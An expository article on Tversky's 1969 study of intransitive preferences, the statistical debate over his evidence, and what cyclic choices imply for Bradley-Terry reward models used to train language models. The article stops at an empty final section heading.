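# Tversky's "Intransitivity of Preferences" (1969) and its bearing on reward modeling

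## Transitive choice and the Bradley-Terry model

Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences*, published in *Psychological Review* in 1969, is a mathematical psychology paper about people whose choices form a cycle. Offered two options at a time, they choose a over b and b over c, but c over a. Psychologists have disputed what his data show since 1985. More recently, the paper has been cited in machine learning, where developers train language models on human comparisons of their responses. The usual method gives each response a single score, and preferences based on such scores cannot form a cycle. How much the paper counts against that method depends on what "preference" means when people's choices vary, and on which patterns of choice a single score rules out.

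Preferences are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A cycle is a set of preferences that runs in a circle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. A measure of value that gives each option a single score cannot represent a cycle. Suppose the score u(x) is greater than u(y) exactly when the person prefers x to y. The cycle above would then require u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x), so u(x) would have to exceed itself.

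Transitivity is also enough for a scoring to exist, at least when there are finitely many options and the person prefers one option in every pair. Each option's score can be the number of other options it beats. If x beats y, then by transitivity x also beats everything y beats, so x has the higher score. Tversky gives the more general result, which allows for indifference and countably many options. These scores only rank the options and don't measure how much better x is than y.

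### Preference as a choice rate

People who face the same pair of options twice often choose differently the second time. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, Davidson and Marschak (1958) considered how a theorist might respond. One can call the reversal an error, argue that the two occasions did not really offer the same options, or take every reversal as a sign of indifference, though they expected that indifference would then turn up nearly everywhere. They instead built the probabilities of choice into the theory.

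P(x,y) is the probability that a person who must choose between x and y chooses x, so P(x,y) + P(y,x) = 1. The person is defined as preferring x to y if P(x,y) is greater than 1/2. The probabilistic version of transitivity, called weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if P(x,y) and P(y,z) are both at least 1/2, then P(x,z) is also at least 1/2. For someone who chooses x over y 60 percent of the time and y over z 70 percent of the time, the condition holds if they choose x over z 55 percent of the time but fails if they do so 40 percent of the time.

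Strong stochastic transitivity is stricter and requires that, under the same conditions, P(x,z) be at least as large as the larger of the other two rates. The person in the example would have to choose x over z at least 70 percent of the time, so 55 percent now fails and 75 percent passes. Davidson and Marschak prove an equivalent version that is perhaps easier to picture: if x beats y at least half the time, then x does at least as well as y against any third option.

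The weak condition is coarse because it depends only on whether a choice rate is above or below one half, so 0.51 and 0.99 count as the same preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010) call this disappointing in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*. In effect, testing the condition means finding the majority among a person's repeated choices for each pair and checking whether those majorities are transitive.

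### One score for each option

The Bradley-Terry model ties the choice rates to scores. Each option has one score s, and

P(x,y) = σ(s(x) − s(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at t = 0, so two options with equal scores are chosen equally often. An option whose score is higher by 1 is chosen about 73 percent of the time, and one whose score is higher by 2 about 88 percent. Adding the same constant to all the scores does not change the choice probabilities. With π = e^s, the formula becomes π(x)/(π(x) + π(y)). Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952.

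In 1959, R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula for pairs from an axiom about choices from sets of any size. Under Luce's axiom, removing options from a set does not change the relative probabilities of choosing the others. If someone picks x, y and z from a set of three with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, then the probability of picking x from x and y alone is 50/80, or 62.5 percent. Some writers therefore call the Bradley-Terry model the Bradley-Terry-Luce model.

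In language-model training the options are responses to a prompt. The score comes from a reward model, usually a neural network that takes a prompt and a response as input and returns a number r. An annotator compares two responses and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. Under the Bradley-Terry model that judgment has probability σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Developers adjust the network to make the judgments they have collected as probable as possible, a procedure known as maximum likelihood, which Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, give as the standard one. In practice this means minimising the average, over all the comparisons, of the loss

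−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.11 if the reward model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 90 percent and rises to 2.30 if the probability is 10 percent. Each training step widens the gap between the two scores in proportion to 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), so a judgment the model already predicts confidently changes the scores very little. The trained reward model's scores then guide the training of the language model. Some methods skip the separate reward model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in the survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, show that the best known of these, direct preference optimization, minimises the same loss, with a score computed from the language model's own probabilities. It therefore still relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption.

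### What the model rules out

The odds of x over y are P(x,y)/P(y,x), and in the Bradley-Terry model their logarithm is s(x) − s(y). Since s(x) − s(z) is the sum of s(x) − s(y) and s(y) − s(z), the log-odds of x over z are the sum of the log-odds of x over y and of y over z. Suppose annotators choose x over y at a rate of 0.70 and y over z at a rate of 0.70. Each rate has log-odds of log(0.70/0.30), about 0.847. The sum is about 1.695, so under the model they must choose x over z at a rate of σ(1.695), about 0.845.

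The Bradley-Terry model implies both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y and y beats z at least half the time, neither score difference is negative, so their sum is at least as large as either of them. The logistic function is increasing, so P(x,z) is at least as large as both P(x,y) and P(y,z). This is strong stochastic transitivity, which implies the weak condition. Strong stochastic transitivity does not imply the model, however. In the example, it allows any rate from 0.70 upwards, while the model allows only 0.845. A data set can therefore contradict the model without containing anything like a cycle. Raheja and Pochhi describe the model's transitivity assumption as the claim that x beats z "with high probability", which is too strong because rates of 0.51 for x over y and y over z imply a rate of only 0.52 for x over z.

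The model also allows circles in single choices. With the rates above, and with independent choices, a person will choose x over y, y over z and z over x with probability 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.155, or about 0.076. The opposite circle has probability 0.845 × 0.30 × 0.30, also about 0.076. Hamilton and colleagues show that this equality, when it holds for every three options, is equivalent to the model. One circular set of answers is therefore poor evidence against the model. A circle in the majority choices would be good evidence, as would circles that repeatedly run in the same direction.

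Suppose someone fits the Bradley-Terry model to intransitive data in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, each in 20 of 30 comparisons. Every option then has 30 wins in 60 comparisons. The maximum-likelihood fit gives all three options equal scores, because this makes each option's expected number of wins equal its observed number. The fitted model therefore predicts 0.5 for every pair, although one option in each pair wins two thirds of the time. More comparisons in the same proportions would leave the average loss at 0.693, while a model free to predict two thirds for each pair would reach 0.637. The scores would also be equal if the cycle ran the other way or if the annotators had tossed coins.

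The even result depends on comparing each pair equally often. If the comparisons between x and y are doubled to 60 and every majority stays at two thirds, the fit ranks x first, z second and y last. This ranking comes from how often each pair was shown. The fitted model predicts that x beats z about 53 percent of the time, although annotators choose z over x two times out of three.

### Majority cycles without intransitive people

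Two-thirds majorities can form a cycle even when nobody has a cyclic preference. In the standard example, Condorcet's paradox, three voters rank three options from best to worst as xyz, yzx and zxy. The first and third voters put x above y, the first and second put y above z, and the second and third put z above x, so the three two-to-one majorities form a cycle. The paradox is named after the eighteenth-century French theorist of voting, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces the observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writing on church elections.

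Regenwetter and colleagues apply the example to one person whose ranking varies from one choice to the next. If each of the three rankings holds a third of the time, this person's choice rates violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though each choice follows a transitive ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore reject violations of the weak condition as proof of intransitive preference and use other tests, including the triangle inequality. A reward model is fitted only to the pooled comparisons, so its scores come out equal whether the cycle exists in one person's preferences or arises from combining many people's.

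The example also shows the limit of a common argument for strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose each option has a fixed score, every choice adds random noise to both scores, and the person takes the option with the higher total. If the noise is independent across options and always has the same distribution, P(x,y) is the same increasing function of s(x) − s(y) for every pair, and strong stochastic transitivity follows as above. Noise with a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like but lopsided, yields the Bradley-Terry model. Normal noise yields the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's older model, which would put the third rate in the earlier example at 0.853 instead of 0.845.

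A model in which the utilities themselves vary need not behave this way. Here are momentary utilities that produce the three rankings:

| Option | When the ranking is xyz | When it is yzx | When it is zxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each option is worth 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so all three have the same distribution of utilities and the same average. The cycle comes from the dependence between the three utilities. If they were drawn independently, each option would be as likely to beat another as to lose to it. Chawla and colleagues write that all "random utility models" satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which is true because they use the term only for models with fixed scores and independent, identically distributed noise. Regenwetter and colleagues use the term more broadly, allowing the utilities to have any joint distribution without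 ties. Under their definition, the table is also a random utility model, and it violates even weak stochastic transitivity.

### The evidence before 1969

According to Tversky, experimenters looked for violations of weak stochastic transitivity in preferences at least seven times between 1953 and 1962 and never found a significant one. The closest results to a positive finding involved judgments other than preferences. H. William Morrison found some evidence of predictable intransitivity in judgments of which collection was more numerous, and Roger Shepard produced a striking circularity in judgments of pitch.

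The study by Davidson and Marschak is one of the seven, and it illustrates how much evidence such a null result provided. Seventeen Stanford students made 319 choices each, nearly all between small money wagers on the throw of a die. In a pilot study people had tended to repeat their earlier answers, apparently from memory, so in the main experiment no student saw the same pair of wagers twice. The experimenters therefore could not estimate the choice rate for any pair, and counted circular triples instead. Random choice would have produced an average of 19 circular triples among the 76 that tested transitivity between wagers, and the students averaged 10.4. Davidson and Marschak accepted weak stochastic transitivity for all seventeen, but someone choosing at random would have passed their test about 24 percent of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity also passed a far stricter test that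 pooled the students, but this test treated them as one population.

Counting circles has a deeper weakness, which Morrison pointed out in 1963. With k options, where k is odd, at most a fraction (k + 1)/(4(k − 2)) of all triples can be circular. That maximum is one half for five options but only 29 percent for 21, close to the 25 percent expected from random choice, so with many options systematic intransitivity looks much like noise. Tversky thought that most earlier experiments had this problem because they used many options and repeated each only a few times. He also thought that an experimenter without a theory of where to look was unlikely to find a consistent violation of transitivity. He proposed repeating a few options many times, using gambles designed so that a particular rule of choice would produce circular preferences.

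## The 1969 experiments and theory

### The lexicographic semiorder

The rule that Tversky chose is the lexicographic semiorder. It decides by the main attribute when two options differ on it by more than a threshold, and otherwise by a second attribute. His example is an employer who cares far more about job applicants' intelligence than about their experience, but who knows that intelligence scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer ignores small differences in intelligence and takes the more experienced applicant when the scores are close. Suppose the threshold is 1 and three applicants have these scores:

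| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 6 |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 4 | 2 |

The intelligence scores of x and y differ by 1, which does not exceed the threshold, so the employer goes by experience and chooses x. For the same reason, the employer chooses y over z. But the intelligence scores of x and z differ by 2, which exceeds the threshold, so the employer goes by intelligence and chooses z over x, and the preferences form a cycle.

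The cycle arises because closeness is not transitive, since 2 is close to 3 and 3 is close to 4, but 2 is not close to 4. With a threshold below 1, intelligence would decide every pair and the ranking would be z, y, x, while with a threshold of 2 or more, experience would decide every pair and reverse the ranking to x, y, z. An experimenter who wants to observe a cycle therefore has to space the options to suit the person's threshold.

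"Lexicographic" refers to alphabetical order, in which the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters are the same (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007, *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*). "Semiorder" is Luce's term for an ordering in which very small differences count as none. An earlier version of the example appears in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955), which describes a Mr. S. who can be a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the higher rank when the salaries differ by $500, but he prefers the lowest rank to the highest when they differ by $1,000.

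### Choices between gambles

For the first experiment Tversky made five gambles, each with one prize and otherwise no payoff:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Chance of a win | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Expected value | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

A card for each gamble showed the payoff in figures and the chance of winning as the black sector of a disc. One step along the list widens the sector by only 15 degrees, which is easy to overlook, while the 25-cent difference in payoff is plain. Without figures for the chances, participants could not work out the expected values. Tversky predicted that some people would choose between neighbouring gambles by payoff, but between distant ones by the chance of winning or the expected value, both of which favour the gamble nearer e. Anyone who prefers a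 to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a, has intransitive preferences. The display may have made such cycles slightly more common. Birnbaum and Gutierrez, who used the same gambles, found cycles slightly more often when they showed the chances as graphics without numbers, though few of their participants showed them even then.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a pretest in which they chose three times between each pair of neighbours and three times between a and e. To qualify for the main experiment, a student had to favour the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and also favour e over a. Eight students qualified, whereas about three (16 percent) would have qualified by choosing at random. The eight came back once a week for five weeks and chose between every pair four times per session, making 20 choices per pair. Tversky mixed in pairs of unrelated gambles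 to make earlier answers harder to remember, and afterwards the students were not sure whether any pair had come up twice. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, reprint the choice rates of participant 1. Each figure is the rate at which this student chose the gamble in the row over the one in the column:

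| | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| b | | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| c | | | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| d | | | | 0.85 |

The student chose the higher payoff in 81 percent of choices between adjacent gambles, 65 percent between gambles two steps apart, 42.5 percent at three steps and 15 percent at four. The majority choice therefore switches from the higher payoff to the better chance of winning between two and three steps. The majority choices form a cycle in five of the ten triples (abd, acd, ace, bce and bde), the most possible with five options.

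A set of scores would capture almost none of the pattern in these choices. Every gamble won close to half of its comparisons, from 46 percent for c to 54 percent for b. Because the student compared all pairs equally often, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the table would give the five gambles nearly equal scores. It would predict a choice rate between 0.44 and 0.56 for every pair, while the actual rates run from 0.15 to 0.85.

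Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. To test whether chance could explain the violations, Tversky set the choice rates that violated transitivity to one half and calculated how much less probable this made each student's choices. For participant 1, these are the rates for a over d, a over e and b over e. The test statistic, twice the drop in log-likelihood, is 11.82 for this participant, of which a over e contributes 10.82. The test rejected weak stochastic transitivity at the 5 percent level for five of the eight students and the semiorder for one. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne identified an error in the test, so these significance levels are open to question.

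The test of the semiorder was also easier to pass, because Tversky's version fixed only the direction of preference between neighbours and between a and e, the same five pairs he had used to select the students. This selection does not undermine a finding that a particular student violates transitivity, since the main experiment used new choices, but it does prevent "five of eight" from being used to estimate how common such people are.

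Tversky then tried other spacings on 36 new students, who took the pretest on three sets of gambles. On the original set, 13 students met the criterion. Only 6 met it when he doubled the steps in the chance of winning, which made neighbouring gambles easier to tell apart. When he kept the original chances but cut the steps in payoff to 10 cents, 8 met it. If the students had chosen by coin toss, between five and six would be expected to meet it, so there is little sign of the pattern in the two altered sets.

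### Choices between college applicants

In the second experiment, 36 undergraduates chose which of two hypothetical applicants to admit to college. A graph showed each applicant's percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility, and applicants who ranked higher on the first always ranked lower on the other two. The instructions told students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most, that the other factors had some value, and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable. These instructions come close to describing the semiorder, so the experiment is better evidence that people can follow such a rule than that they would adopt it unprompted.

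The students first chose once between every pair of ten applicants. Fifteen of them mostly ignored intellectual ability when the applicants were neighbours and mostly followed it when they were far apart. Tversky used these choices to estimate each student's threshold, then gave the student one of four sets of five new applicants. Each set used steps of 3, 6, 9 or 12 points in intellectual ability. He chose the step size so that neighbours differed by less than the student's threshold, applicants two steps apart by exactly the threshold, and the rest by more. About two weeks later, the fifteen chose three times between every pair in their set.

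Three repetitions were too few for the test Tversky had used on the gambles, so he counted intransitive triples among the majority choices. Their share was 0.307. The expected share was 0.199 under the best-fitting choice rates that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity, and 0.302 under the best-fitting rates for the semiorder. The observed share differed statistically significantly from the first figure but not from the second. Coin tossing gives 0.25, so the count alone is not very striking, but the choices themselves are more so. Together, the fifteen students chose the applicant with less intellectual ability 140 times out of 180 between neighbours, 67 out of 135 at two steps, and 18 out of 135 at three or four steps. Tversky had designed the sets to produce this switch, with an even split at the estimated threshold.

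### The additive difference model

An employer who follows the semiorder throws information away, since experience counts for nothing once intelligence has decided. Cycles do not depend on this. Tversky contrasts two ways of comparing options that have several attributes. A person can score each option separately, for instance by adding up the values of its attributes, and then take the option with the higher score. Or the person can compare the options attribute by attribute, value each difference and add up the results. The second procedure is the additive difference model. In this model x is preferred to y when

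φ₁(u₁(x₁) − u₁(y₁)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(xₙ) − uₙ(yₙ)) > 0.

Here uᵢ(xᵢ) is the value of x on attribute i, and the difference function φᵢ turns a difference on that attribute into an advantage or disadvantage. Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and φᵢ(−δ) = −φᵢ(δ), so an advantage for x is an equal disadvantage for y.

Tversky thought the way options are presented would influence which procedure people use. Voters are more likely to score candidates separately if they hear each candidate's whole programme in turn, and to compare them issue by issue if they hear all the candidates on one issue at a time. He also thought comparing options one attribute at a time was often easier, because differences on a single attribute are in the same units and some differences cancel out. Someone choosing between two houses may feel that the differences in style and location balance out, and then only has to decide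 whether the larger house is worth the extra money.

An employer can use all the information about the three job applicants and still choose in a cycle. Suppose the employer squares each difference in intelligence, keeping its sign, and multiplies each difference in experience by 0.75. Applicant x loses 1 to y for intelligence but gains 1.5 for experience, so x beats y by 0.5. The same calculation has y beating z by 0.5. But x loses 4 to z for intelligence and gains only 3 for experience, so z beats x by 1. The cycle arises because doubling a difference in intelligence quadruples its contribution, while doubling a difference in experience only doubles it.

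Tversky's theorem states when the model guarantees transitivity:

- With one attribute, preferences are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive if and only if both attributes have the same difference function apart from a change of unit, that is, φ₁(δ) = φ₂(tδ) for some positive t.
- With three or more, they are transitive if and only if every difference function is linear, that is, φᵢ(δ) = tᵢδ with positive tᵢ.

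With two attributes that pull in opposite directions, the person only has to decide which advantage is larger, and applying the same curve to both does not change the answer. With three attributes, the curve can change the answer. Suppose x = (3, 1, 0), y = (0, 3, 2) and z = (2, 0, 4), and every difference is squared, again keeping its sign. Then x beats y by 9 − 4 − 4 = 1, and y beats z by −4 + 9 − 4 = 1. But comparing x with z gives 1 + 1 − 16 = −14, so z beats x.

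The proof for three attributes uses ties. The two-attribute result allows units to be chosen so that all the attributes share one function φ. Suppose advantages of α and β on two attributes balance a disadvantage of γ on the third, so that φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(γ), and suppose α′, β′ and γ′ balance too. If x ties with y by the first set of differences and y ties with z by the second, transitivity requires x to tie with z. The differences between x and z are the sums α + α′, β + β′ and γ + γ′, so these must also balance. Therefore γ depends linearly on α and β. Since γ equals α when β is zero, and β when α is zero, γ must be α + β. Hence φ(α) + φ(β) = φ(α + β), and the only continuous functions with this property are linear.

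If all the difference functions are linear, the model reduces to adding up a score for each option. If at least one is nonlinear and there are at least three attributes, the possible options must include a cycle, although a given small set of them may not. According to Bouyssou and Pirlot's *‘Additive difference’ models without additivity and subtractivity* (2004), the model became popular in psychology partly because it allows such cycles while preferences on each attribute remain orderly.

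The semiorder is a limiting case in which one difference function is zero up to the threshold and then jumps. The experiments cannot easily distinguish it from more gradual versions of the model. Ranyard and colleagues show that, for the five gambles, a rule that shifts gradually from favoring payoff to favoring chance as the gambles get further apart produces the same cycles as a rule that switches at a threshold. Tversky also proposed a version of the additive difference model for choice rates but, as Guo (2018) points out in *Rationality or Irrationality of Preferences?*, he did not test it.

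For models that score each option separately, the corresponding formula is Tversky's equation 9:

P(x,y) = F(u(x) − u(y)),

where F is an increasing function. Tversky's examples are Luce's model, which for pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, and Thurstone's. Since every model of this form satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, a genuine violation of even the weak condition counts against all of them at once. Replacing the logistic curve with another would not help. Nor would a more elaborate way of computing u, because the argument requires only that each option has a single score.

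### Tversky's interpretation

Tversky believed that such cycles also occur outside the laboratory. He gave the example of a man who sets out to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible, so he adds it. He adds a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 for the same reason, and ends up with every accessory and a price of $2,593. He may then prefer the simplest car, because he is not willing to pay $504 for all the extras together.

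Most of the students said that people's preferences are transitive and should be. In the second experiment, none had noticed the cycles in their own choices, and a few denied that such cycles were possible and asked to see the record. When shown the cycles, one student supposed there had been a mistake, but called the semiorder "a reasonable way to make choices" after hearing it explained. Tversky suggests that people overlook their own cycles because they regard transitivity as a matter of logic and can always attribute a reversal to a change of taste. He adds that they tend to choose in sequence, so after choosing y over x and then z over y, a person rarely goes back to compare z with x, which may no longer be available.

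Tversky calls transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour and repeats the standard argument for it, the money pump. Davidson and colleagues, who credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation, had illustrated it with a Mr. S. The department head lets Mr. S. pay a small sum to move from the assistant to the associate professorship, which he prefers, and another $25 to move up to the full professorship. The department head then offers him, for a further payment, the assistant professorship, which he prefers to the full one. Mr. S. ends up back where he started, with less money. Davidson and colleagues also say that such preferences make a rational choice impossible, since whichever job he takes, he prefers another. Tversky himself adds that if preferences form a cycle and an applicant is selected through a series of paired comparisons, the winner depends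 on the order in which the pairs come up.

Tversky doubted that his participants were irrational. Evaluating complicated options takes effort, and a shortcut that compares them attribute by attribute may serve a person better overall than scoring each option separately, even if it sometimes produces a cycle. People who use such a shortcut assume that nobody has arranged the world to exploit it, but Tversky had arranged his gambles and applicants to do so. He wrote that the experiments addressed "whether reliable intransitivities can be produced, and under what conditions", rather than whether human preferences are in general transitive.

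## The dispute over the evidence, 1985 to the present

### The corrected test

Tversky compared his test statistic with a chi-square distribution to decide which students had significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Iverson and Falmagne (1985), in *Statistical issues in measurement*, showed that this was the wrong distribution. When choices violate the condition, the best-fitting rates that satisfy it include some at exactly one half, the boundary of what it permits, and the usual theory does not hold there. In the simplest case, a condition requires one rate to be at least one half, and the true rate is exactly one half. About half of all samples then fall on the permitted side and give a test statistic of zero, which a chi-square distribution does not allow for. Under Iverson and Falmagne's corrected test, one of the eight students had a significant violation, whereas Tversky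 had reported five.

Few people noticed the correction. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) counted over 600 citations of Tversky's paper in the previous 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction. At least 110 works published after 1985 still reported that Tversky had demonstrated violations of transitivity or of rational choice.

Iverson, who co-wrote the correction, later reached a different conclusion. In 2005 he, Myung and Karabatsos used a Bayesian method to compare several models of the same choices, and Tversky's conclusions did better than the alternatives. Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out the explanation they favour, that a person's ranking changes from one choice to the next.

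### Changing rankings and the triangle inequality

Tversky had written that inconsistency alone could not explain violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues answer with a story about a student, Jim, who offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places three times a week. Out of 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. Jim begins to doubt that she is rational, but she explains that she always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught, which is beside the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays. The three classrooms give three different rankings by distance, which together produce a majority cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

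Jim considers switching to Bob's adviser, who chooses the alumni centre over the library 90 percent of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90 percent of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70 percent of the time. These rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, but nobody who always picks the nearest place could produce them. Such a person would be nearer to the library than to the alumni centre on 10 percent of occasions, and nearer to the coffee shop than to the library on 10 percent. On at least 80 percent of occasions, then, the alumni centre would be nearer than the library and the library nearer than the coffee shop. The person would therefore choose the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80 percent of the time, not 70 percent.

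The same argument applies to any mixture of transitive orders, the hypothesis that each single choice follows some transitive ranking, but that the ranking varies from one choice to the next. It yields the triangle inequality:

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

The left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 for Jim's adviser and 1.1 for Bob's. Five options give 20 such inequalities, and a mixture of transitive orders fits the choice rates exactly when all of them hold. With more than five options, the inequalities are still necessary but no longer sufficient. The two advisers' choice rates show that neither the triangle inequality nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The triangle inequality is stricter in the sense that, for three options, two thirds of all possible combinations of choice rates satisfy it, while three quarters satisfy weak stochastic transitivity.

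The Bradley-Terry model satisfies every triangle inequality because it has strong stochastic transitivity, which guarantees them. So anyone whose true choice rates violate one cannot have a single score for each option. But satisfying the inequalities does not mean that such scores exist, since Jim's adviser satisfies them and no set of scores reproduces her choice rates.

### Tversky's students and an unscreened sample

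Six of Tversky's eight students had choice rates outside the bounds. Participant 1 broke six of the 20 inequalities, but none by much. This student chose a over c 70 percent of the time and c over e 60 percent of the time, so a mixture requires choosing a over e at least 30 percent of the time, or in 6 of the 20 choices. The student did so only three times. A joint test of all the inequalities gives p = .34, so chance could easily account for the violations. Chance is a less plausible explanation for participant 3, who chose a over d 60 percent of the time and d over e every time. A mixture requires this student to choose a over e at least 12 times out of 20, but the student did so only 5 times, and the joint test gives p = .01. For participant 6, it gives p = .05.

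Regenwetter and colleagues find a significant violation only for participant 3. They suggest that it may be a false positive, because Tversky had picked his eight participants from 18 volunteers for their apparent intransitivity. That is possible, but if all 18 satisfied the inequalities, a result this extreme would occur at most about one time in six.

They then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without a pretest. They converted Tversky's payoffs to 2007 dollars, making the top prize $28, and again collected 20 choices for each pair. They added a set of money gambles with equal expected values and a set with prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Each student made 818 choices, including unrelated ones that separated the repetitions. With Tversky's gambles, four students violated the inequalities, but only participant 16 did so significantly. Only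 participant 16 violated them significantly with the equal-value gambles, and nobody did with the non-money prizes.

Chance alone would produce about one significant result among 18, but it poorly explains one person failing twice with p below .01. To check that the test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated choices from 1,000 randomly selected sets of rates outside the bounds, and the test detected 76.6 percent of them. But randomly selected rates are often far from transitive, so the test probably detects a smaller share of cycles as mild as participant 1's.

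### What choice rates leave open

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that weak stochastic transitivity was a poor test, but argued that the triangle inequality had the same flaw. A person might answer all three questions about x, y and z in each of many sessions, choosing x over y, y over z and z over x in two thirds of the sessions and making the opposite choices in the rest. Every session contains a cycle, but the choice rates are the same as those of Jim's adviser, and they satisfy the triangle inequality. Only the combinations of answers within a session distinguish the two people. Tversky's data do not survive in a form that allows this analysis.

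Choice rates can also make a transitive person look intransitive. *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021) gives the example of a person who always prefers x to y, y to z, and x to z, but answers wrongly 10 percent of the time on the first two pairs and 30 percent of the time on the third. The resulting rates are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7, the same as those of Bob's adviser. The mixture of transitive orders does not allow for mistakes, so it cannot fit even a person with one fixed ranking if mistakes are frequent enough on the third pair.

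Birnbaum's alternative is the true-and-error model. The experimenter asks each question twice within a short session, and the model treats any reversal as a mistake. If a person gives the wrong answer with probability e, and mistakes are independent, the two answers disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A reversal rate of 18 percent implies an error rate of 10 percent. Once the experimenter knows the error rates, they can use the frequencies of the answer patterns to estimate how often each true pattern occurs, including the two cycles. Someone who chooses x half the time might prefer x in half the sessions, with the same 10 percent error rate, and reverse an answer 18 percent of the time within a session. If each choice were an independent draw, the two answers would disagree 50 percent of the time.

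Regenwetter and colleagues' test assumes such independent draws. Birnbaum found in their data that 15 of the 18 students gave more similar answers in repetitions close together than in those far apart, so preferences seem to have drifted during the experiment. He also found that participant 4, who had passed the triangle inequality test (p = .09), preferred a to b, b to c and c to d, but d to a, in 12 of the 20 repetitions. Under independence and transitivity, this pattern should occur in at most 32 percent of repetitions, so 12 would be very unlikely (p = .008), although this p-value does not account for the five sets of four gambles he could have looked at. Regenwetter and other colleagues disputed his analysis of independence in 2013, and Birnbaum replied the same year.

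### How common are the cycles?

Birnbaum and Gutierrez found far fewer cycles than Tversky's pretest had suggested. They gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students, and to another 327 with the prizes multiplied by 100, and asked about each pair twice. For gambles a, c and e, only five students in the first group and one in the second showed Tversky's cycle both times, and equally many showed the opposite cycle both times. Birnbaum and Gutierrez used the true-and-error model to estimate that about 5 percent of the first group and 1 percent of the second had truly cyclic preferences. Most people preferred the gamble with the better chance of winning. The estimate was about 6 percent for other participants, who saw the chances only as pie charts.

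Birnbaum and Gutierrez suspect that the cycles come from perception. Someone who sees two similar sectors as equal, but otherwise weighs chance and payoff in a transitive way, would produce the same cycles. To test this against the semiorder, they offered a choice between a risky gamble paying $7.25 or $1.25 and a safer one paying $4.25 or $3.25, with the same chance of the larger prize in both. Under the semiorder or an additive difference model, that shared chance should not affect the choice. Yet an estimated 95 percent of people preferred the safer gamble when the chance was 5 percent, and only 7 percent did when the chance was 95 percent. Of the 37 people whose choices met Tversky's pretest criterion, 26 made this switch every time.

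Other gambles produce more cycles. In a 2018 study by David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna, 100 people chose between gambles with three equally likely prizes. In one set, x paid £15, £15 or £3, y always paid £10, and z paid £27, £5 or £5. A person who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more would choose x over y, y over z and z over x. In *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (2020), Birnbaum reports that nobody repeated this cycle, but 26 people repeated the opposite one. He estimated that 51 percent of people had the opposite cycle in this set, though the model fitted badly there, and that an average of 18 percent did across all 11 sets. He found the evidence convincing in three.

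For the 2021 study, Birnbaum used four of these sets, with the prizes in dollars, and had 22 people answer each question 60 times over 30 short sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. One had the cycle predicted for x, y and z an estimated 95 percent of the time. Another began with mostly transitive answers but always gave that cycle in the last eight sessions. That person's overall choice rates satisfied the triangle inequality in all four sets, so the test that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend would have missed the cycle. It is still very uncertain how common cycles are. With the gambles described above, the opposite cycle's estimated share was 51 percent in Butler and Pogrebna's data but 2 percent in the new study.

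### The 2024 reanalysis

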